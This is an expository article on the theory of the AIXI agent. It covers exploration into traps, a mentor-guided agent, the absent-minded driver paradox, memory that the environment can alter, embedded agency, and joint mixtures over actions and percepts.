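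The bound grows roughly in proportion to N, the number of candidates, so allowing programs to be one bit longer roughly doubles it. Lattimore and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. Their example is a set of MDPs, each with four states and N actions, where a different action is best in each MDP. It is much like OnlyOne with random rewards.

An infinite class also has a finite bound if a finite number of groups can cover it and any given policy has nearly the same value in all the environments within a group. The class of all computable environments has no such bound.

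### Exploring into traps

An agent that cannot rule out any computable environment has to explore dangerous actions too. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually tries everything, again and again. If it has tried something only five times, there is a computable environment in which the sixth attempt brings maximum reward forever. The agent can't ignore this environment, because it fits all the agent's past percepts.

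One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

If an action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004 per cent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or eventually stops having recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. They call an agent in the second situation "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world can normally harm itself.

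The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximum rewards forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weak asymptotic optimality. According to Cohen and colleagues, the existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and Thompson sampling, have the problem even without the assumption about rewards.

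Asymptotic optimality is a poor goal for an agent in a dangerous world. Even a destroyed agent satisfies it, because no policy could do better from that point. Lattimore and colleagues note a similar flaw in their own measure, since in some classes of environments the quickest way to stop making mistakes is to enter a trap. In a dangerous world, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring can be sensible caution rather than a failure.

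Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. If its horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is among its hypotheses, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help approaches zero. This guarantee is more modest than asymptotic optimality and depends on the mentor's ability to avoid disasters. In a simple environment with traps, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

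### Long histories or weak assumptions

None of the main negative examples needs a long history. Heaven and Hell is an MDP with three states, OnlyOne has a single state, and the lower bound on learning time uses four. An agent that observed the state in every cycle would have the same difficulties if it knew as little about the rules. By contrast, Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent whose mixture contains only ergodic MDPs is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit.

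Recurring states make learning faster when the agent knows that they are Markov states. When Lattimore and colleagues apply their general method, MERL, to all MDPs with a given number of states, its bound grows exponentially with that number, while the bounds of specialized methods grow at most quadratically. MERL tests candidate MDPs only by their returns, so it cannot use the fact that one observed transition is evidence about a huge number of them at once.

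Recurrence can also make exploration safer. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent by Vanessa Kosoy that takes an action in a state only if it has seen its mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, the agent's total regret is finite. An agent that treats complete histories as states can't use this rule, because it never returns to a state where it saw the mentor act.

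These advantages come from knowing which differences between histories don't matter. An agent that plans over histories can have the same knowledge if its mixture contains only environments whose states leave out those differences. It can then count transitions between states as other learners do. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from assuming so little about the world, rather than from using histories.

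Stronger assumptions are risky when they are false. Cohen and colleagues point out that a method designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but a method that assumes ergodicity can fail catastrophically in a world with traps. For example, a delivery robot that assumes it can recover from any mistake has no reason to be more careful near a staircase than at a junction.

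## Whether an agent can have its complete history

The theory of AIXI assumes that the agent has its complete history. This means that the agent forgets nothing, that nothing outside the agent can alter its record, and that the record contains everything about the agent that matters. A real machine can violate all three assumptions.

### The absent-minded driver

In game theory, a player who forgets nothing has perfect recall, and situations that the player can't tell apart form an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define perfect recall as the condition that, for any two situations in the same set, the player passed through the same information sets and took the same actions on the way to each. *Conditional Recall* (2025) splits this into three conditions: players never forget what they did, they never forget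 what they knew, and past, present and future have a clear meaning for them. AIXI meets all three by definition, because its state consists of its past actions and percepts.

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a driver on a highway with two exits that look the same. The driver can't remember whether one has already gone by. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0; the second leads home, worth 4; and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1.

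Always exiting brings 0 and always continuing brings 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver with a complete history would continue at the first exit, leave at the second and get 4. One bit of memory would be enough to do this.

Randomizing helps here only because the same information set comes up twice on one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absent-mindedness, and prove that without it, some deterministic plan is always at least as good as any random one. AIXI therefore never needs to randomize to maximize its expected reward.

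Absent-mindedness can also make planning hard. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), finding the best plan amounts to maximizing a polynomial, as in the driver's case. It is NP-complete even to decide whether some plan reaches a given value or every plan falls short of it by a set margin, so no known method is fast in general. The paper mentions tests in simulation and deleted private data as reasons an AI agent may have imperfect recall.

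### Should the driver change the plan?

Suppose the driver sets out with the best plan, p = 2/3. Over many trips, the driver reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first. On reaching an exit, the driver should therefore assign probability 3/5 to its being the first. If the driver can now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

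At an exit, the original plan has an expected payoff of 1.6, but p = 1/3 gives 1.8. The driver therefore wants to change the plan, although their preferences are the same and they always knew they would reach an exit. The only plan they would not want to change at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9. Judged from the start of the trip, its expected payoff is about 1.19, less than the original plan's 1.33.

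Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit controls only the action there and should treat the behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average at the first exit and 1 at the second, which gives 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

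In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa similarly proposes formulating the problem so that no information set comes up twice on one path. The driver then becomes two agents, either of whom may act first. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein object that this changes the problem. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, their average payoff is 2, which the original driver can't achieve.

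Piccione and Rubinstein remain undecided about the paradox, because the problem doesn't specify whether the driver can revise the plan for later exits. They do think the right rule is to commit to the original plan. That seems sensible for anyone designing a forgetful machine, since the plan a driver would still choose when reconsidering at an exit earns less than the original.

The dispute depends on the fact that the probability of being at the first exit depends on the driver's own plan, and that any revision applies to both exits at once. If the exits had distinct histories, the driver would know which exit this was and could choose a separate action for each. By a standard theorem, a plan is optimal under perfect recall exactly when the agent never wants to revise it along the way. Hutter's proof that AIXI can recompute its plan in every cycle relies on the same fact.

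Forgetting also makes it unclear what the agent should believe. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a road has one exit or two, and the driver passes them all. On reaching an exit, the driver might assign probability 1/3 to each of the three possible positions, or 1/2 to being on the short road. A driver with the second belief will accept a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. If someone offers the bet at every exit, the driver wins $1.10 on the short road but loses $2 on the long one, an average loss of 45 cents per trip. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) links such questions to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what someone should believe after waking with no memory of having woken before.

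### Erased and altered records

Even an agent that never forgets on its own has to store its history somewhere, and in the real world that storage is part of the environment. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose environment can rewrite their memory in every cycle.

An agent with a deterministic policy can detect some forgeries in its history by calculating what it would have done after each recorded observation. If a recorded action differs, the record is false. Hutter pointed out that such an agent doesn't need to store its actions, but storing them makes this check possible.

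Many forgeries pass this check. Suppose the environment lets the agent act for ten cycles, deletes the last five from its memory, changes the last remaining observation and repeats the process. The changed observation could have affected only the deleted actions, so every recorded action is still the one the agent would have chosen. After 1,000 cycles, the environment has altered the record 100 times and the agent remembers only 500 cycles.

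A reliable clock would expose these deletions. But Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment can still deceive a reward-seeking agent like AIXI infinitely often. In some worlds such an agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable, so the environment can write a false record with the right number of cycles and the right actions. They believe an agent that seeks knowledge can be deceived only a finite number of times, because nobody can keep predicting its actions. Encrypting the memory helps only if the environment lets the agent write to that memory.

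Orseau and Ring also prove that a deterministic agent can do much worse than a random one. In a version with two buttons, the environment records which button the agent presses in cycle 2. It then gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the other button, and resets the agent's memory to the same content after every cycle without a reward. A deterministic agent always has the same memory, presses the same button and gets nothing. An agent that presses buttons at random gets a reward half the time. As with the absent-minded driver, randomness helps because the agent can't tell one cycle from another.

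An agent that knows its memory may be false must estimate how likely each environment was to produce that memory. That likelihood depends on the agent's past actions, which came from the policy it is trying to work out. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by giving equal weight to all action sequences of the same length and more weight to earlier cycles than to later ones. They acknowledge that there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

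These results undermine the argument that a complete history is always a Markov state. The true history is a Markov state, but the agent acts on its record of that history. If something outside the agent can change the record, two pasts that require different actions can leave the same record.

### An agent outside its world

An accurate record may still leave out facts about the agent itself. AIXI's history contains the actions it chose, but not the computation that produced them or the hardware that ran it. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant centre their objection to "dualistic" models like AIXI's on this omission. Such models place the agent outside its environment and require it to be larger than the environment.

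Nate Soares illustrates the problem with a game that Wyeth recounts. An agent may take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. Soares argues that AIXI can't understand this danger, because in its model thinking doesn't produce heat.

Wyeth doesn't find the example convincing. An approximation of AIXI that controls its own calculations could learn from experience that long calculations are followed by destroyed prizes. AIXI doesn't learn to expect its hardware to carry out actions it didn't choose, so the case is harder if overheating makes this happen, as radiation does in Wyeth's other example.

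The objection is therefore strongest when something interferes with the agent's memory or choices. Ordinary side effects of computation can show up in the agent's percepts, and an agent with a history can learn from them.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this idea under the name joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI applies the universal mixture to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so each program has to produce the actions too.

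Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose that in hypothesis A, the agent presses left 90 per cent of the time and pressing left brings a reward. In hypothesis B, it presses left 10 per cent of the time and never gets a reward. If A and B start with equal weights, pressing left raises the probability of A to 0.9, so joint AIXI expects a reward with probability 0.9. Ordinary AIXI takes the press as a given input and doesn't update on it, so it expects a reward with probability 0.5.

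Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this repair fails. The repair is in doubt because joint AIXI's hypotheses do not include its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter therefore examine the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

The joint mixture can provably fail even in a world that copies the agent's action, 0 or 1, into its reward. For some action sequences, the probability that the mixture gives to the correct percept repeatedly falls at least a fixed amount below 1, so the probability it gives to all the percepts together falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, because the copying program is short.

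The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions. If the agent always pressed 1, which is the best policy in this world, the whole sequence would be computable and the mixture would learn it.

Rescaling the mixture's probabilities is also a partial remedy. Its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If it gives the correct percept 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the correct percept about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this rescaling, the joint mixture learns every deterministic computable environment as long as the percepts continue, whatever actions the agent takes.

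Together, the two theorems show that the unscaled mixture fails in the copying world because it keeps giving some probability to the sequence ending. If it instead kept expecting the wrong percept, rescaling would not correct the failure. This is milder than confusing 0 with 1, but it could still distort the plans of an agent that interprets the end of its percepts as death.

| Question about the joint mixture | Answer |
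|---|---|
| Can some actions stop it from learning the copying world? | Yes, proved |
| Can this happen in deterministic worlds after rescaling? | No, proved |
| Does rescaling also work in worlds with randomness? | Open, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely |
| Would joint AIXI itself ever choose such actions? | Open |
| Does it learn as fast as AIXI's ordinary mixture? | Open |

Wyeth and Hutter confirm that predicting actions and percepts together can prevent learning, but they don't show that joint AIXI behaves badly. They also don't test the objections about altered memory or limited computation. In July 2026, the open questions listed in *Announcing AIXI Labs* still included rescaling the universal mixture and modelling agents that reason about themselves.

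### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single mixture for actions and percepts. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which gives the probability of the agent's next action after any history and the probability of the next percept after that action. The agent updates its beliefs after each action and again after each percept.

The agent chooses an action by looking for the policy with the highest expected reward. It calculates that reward from the mixture's predictions of percepts, using the policy in place of the mixture's predictions of the agent's own actions. Every prediction still depends on the complete history, as in AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own behaviour become accurate if the mixture satisfies the grain-of-truth requirement.

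Joint AIXI doesn't meet this requirement. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with either a reflective oracle or a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which can reason about universes in which agents use the same predictor. The inductor solves the problem of self-reference mathematically, but the resulting ideal agent still has unlimited computing power.

Modelling itself as part of a universe can change what the agent does. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent believes that the other player is a near-copy that makes the same choice 90 per cent of the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own always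 defects.

The universal mixture encourages such reasoning. If an agent and its opponent each take 1,000 bits to describe, a universe containing both takes about 2,000 bits if they are unrelated but only slightly more than 1,000 if they are copies, so the mixture gives the universe with copies far more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always contains links of this kind between agent and environment.

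Whether the agent cooperates depends on its decision theory as well as on its being part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about everything connected with it. Under causal decision theory, the agent would update its beliefs about universes only on percepts, and it would defect. They say they chose evidential decision theory because it allows new forms of cooperation and matches how current AI models predict text and actions.

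Their universes cover the agent's behaviour but not its storage. The equations always use the true history, so the theorems don't apply to an agent with an altered record.

### Repair the history or drop the boundary?

Wyeth defends the first option. In his series *AIXI Agent foundations*, he mainly argues that researchers should state AIXI's limitations rigorously within the theory, and he expects that many of them can be repaired there or never arise in practice. He shows informally that with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture and separate mixtures for policy and environment assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor. If so, an agent can start by assuming either that there is a boundary between itself and the world or that there is none, and evidence can correct the assumption if it is wrong.

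*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) starts from the environment, which computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. In the paper's most extreme model, the agent is a set of bits on the environment's tape, so it has no protected history. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

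The repairs are convincing for the problem of an agent predicting its own behaviour, but much less convincing for the problem of limited computation. Wyeth himself no longer believes that AIXI's theory can address limited computation directly, because an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a notepad.

To decide between the two views, researchers could study worlds defined without a boundary between agent and environment, as in Orseau and Ring's model. A theorem would favour repair if it showed that an agent reasoning over its recorded actions and percepts eventually does nearly as well as any program that could run in its place. The boundary would be the wrong starting point if, in some realistic class of worlds, every such agent kept losing a fixed amount of reward while a program that reasoned directly about its own hardware did not.

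Both programs would need the same limits on memory and computation. Otherwise the comparison would be uninformative because, as Meulemans and colleagues note, one can always construct an agent with the usual boundary that behaves exactly like their embedded one.

None of the existing results meets this standard. Orseau and Ring's two-button world defeats only deterministic agents, and Wyeth and Hutter's counterexample needs an adversary to choose the actions. A proof that joint AIXI also fails to learn when it chooses its own actions would rule it out as a repair, but not the repairs based on reflective oracles.
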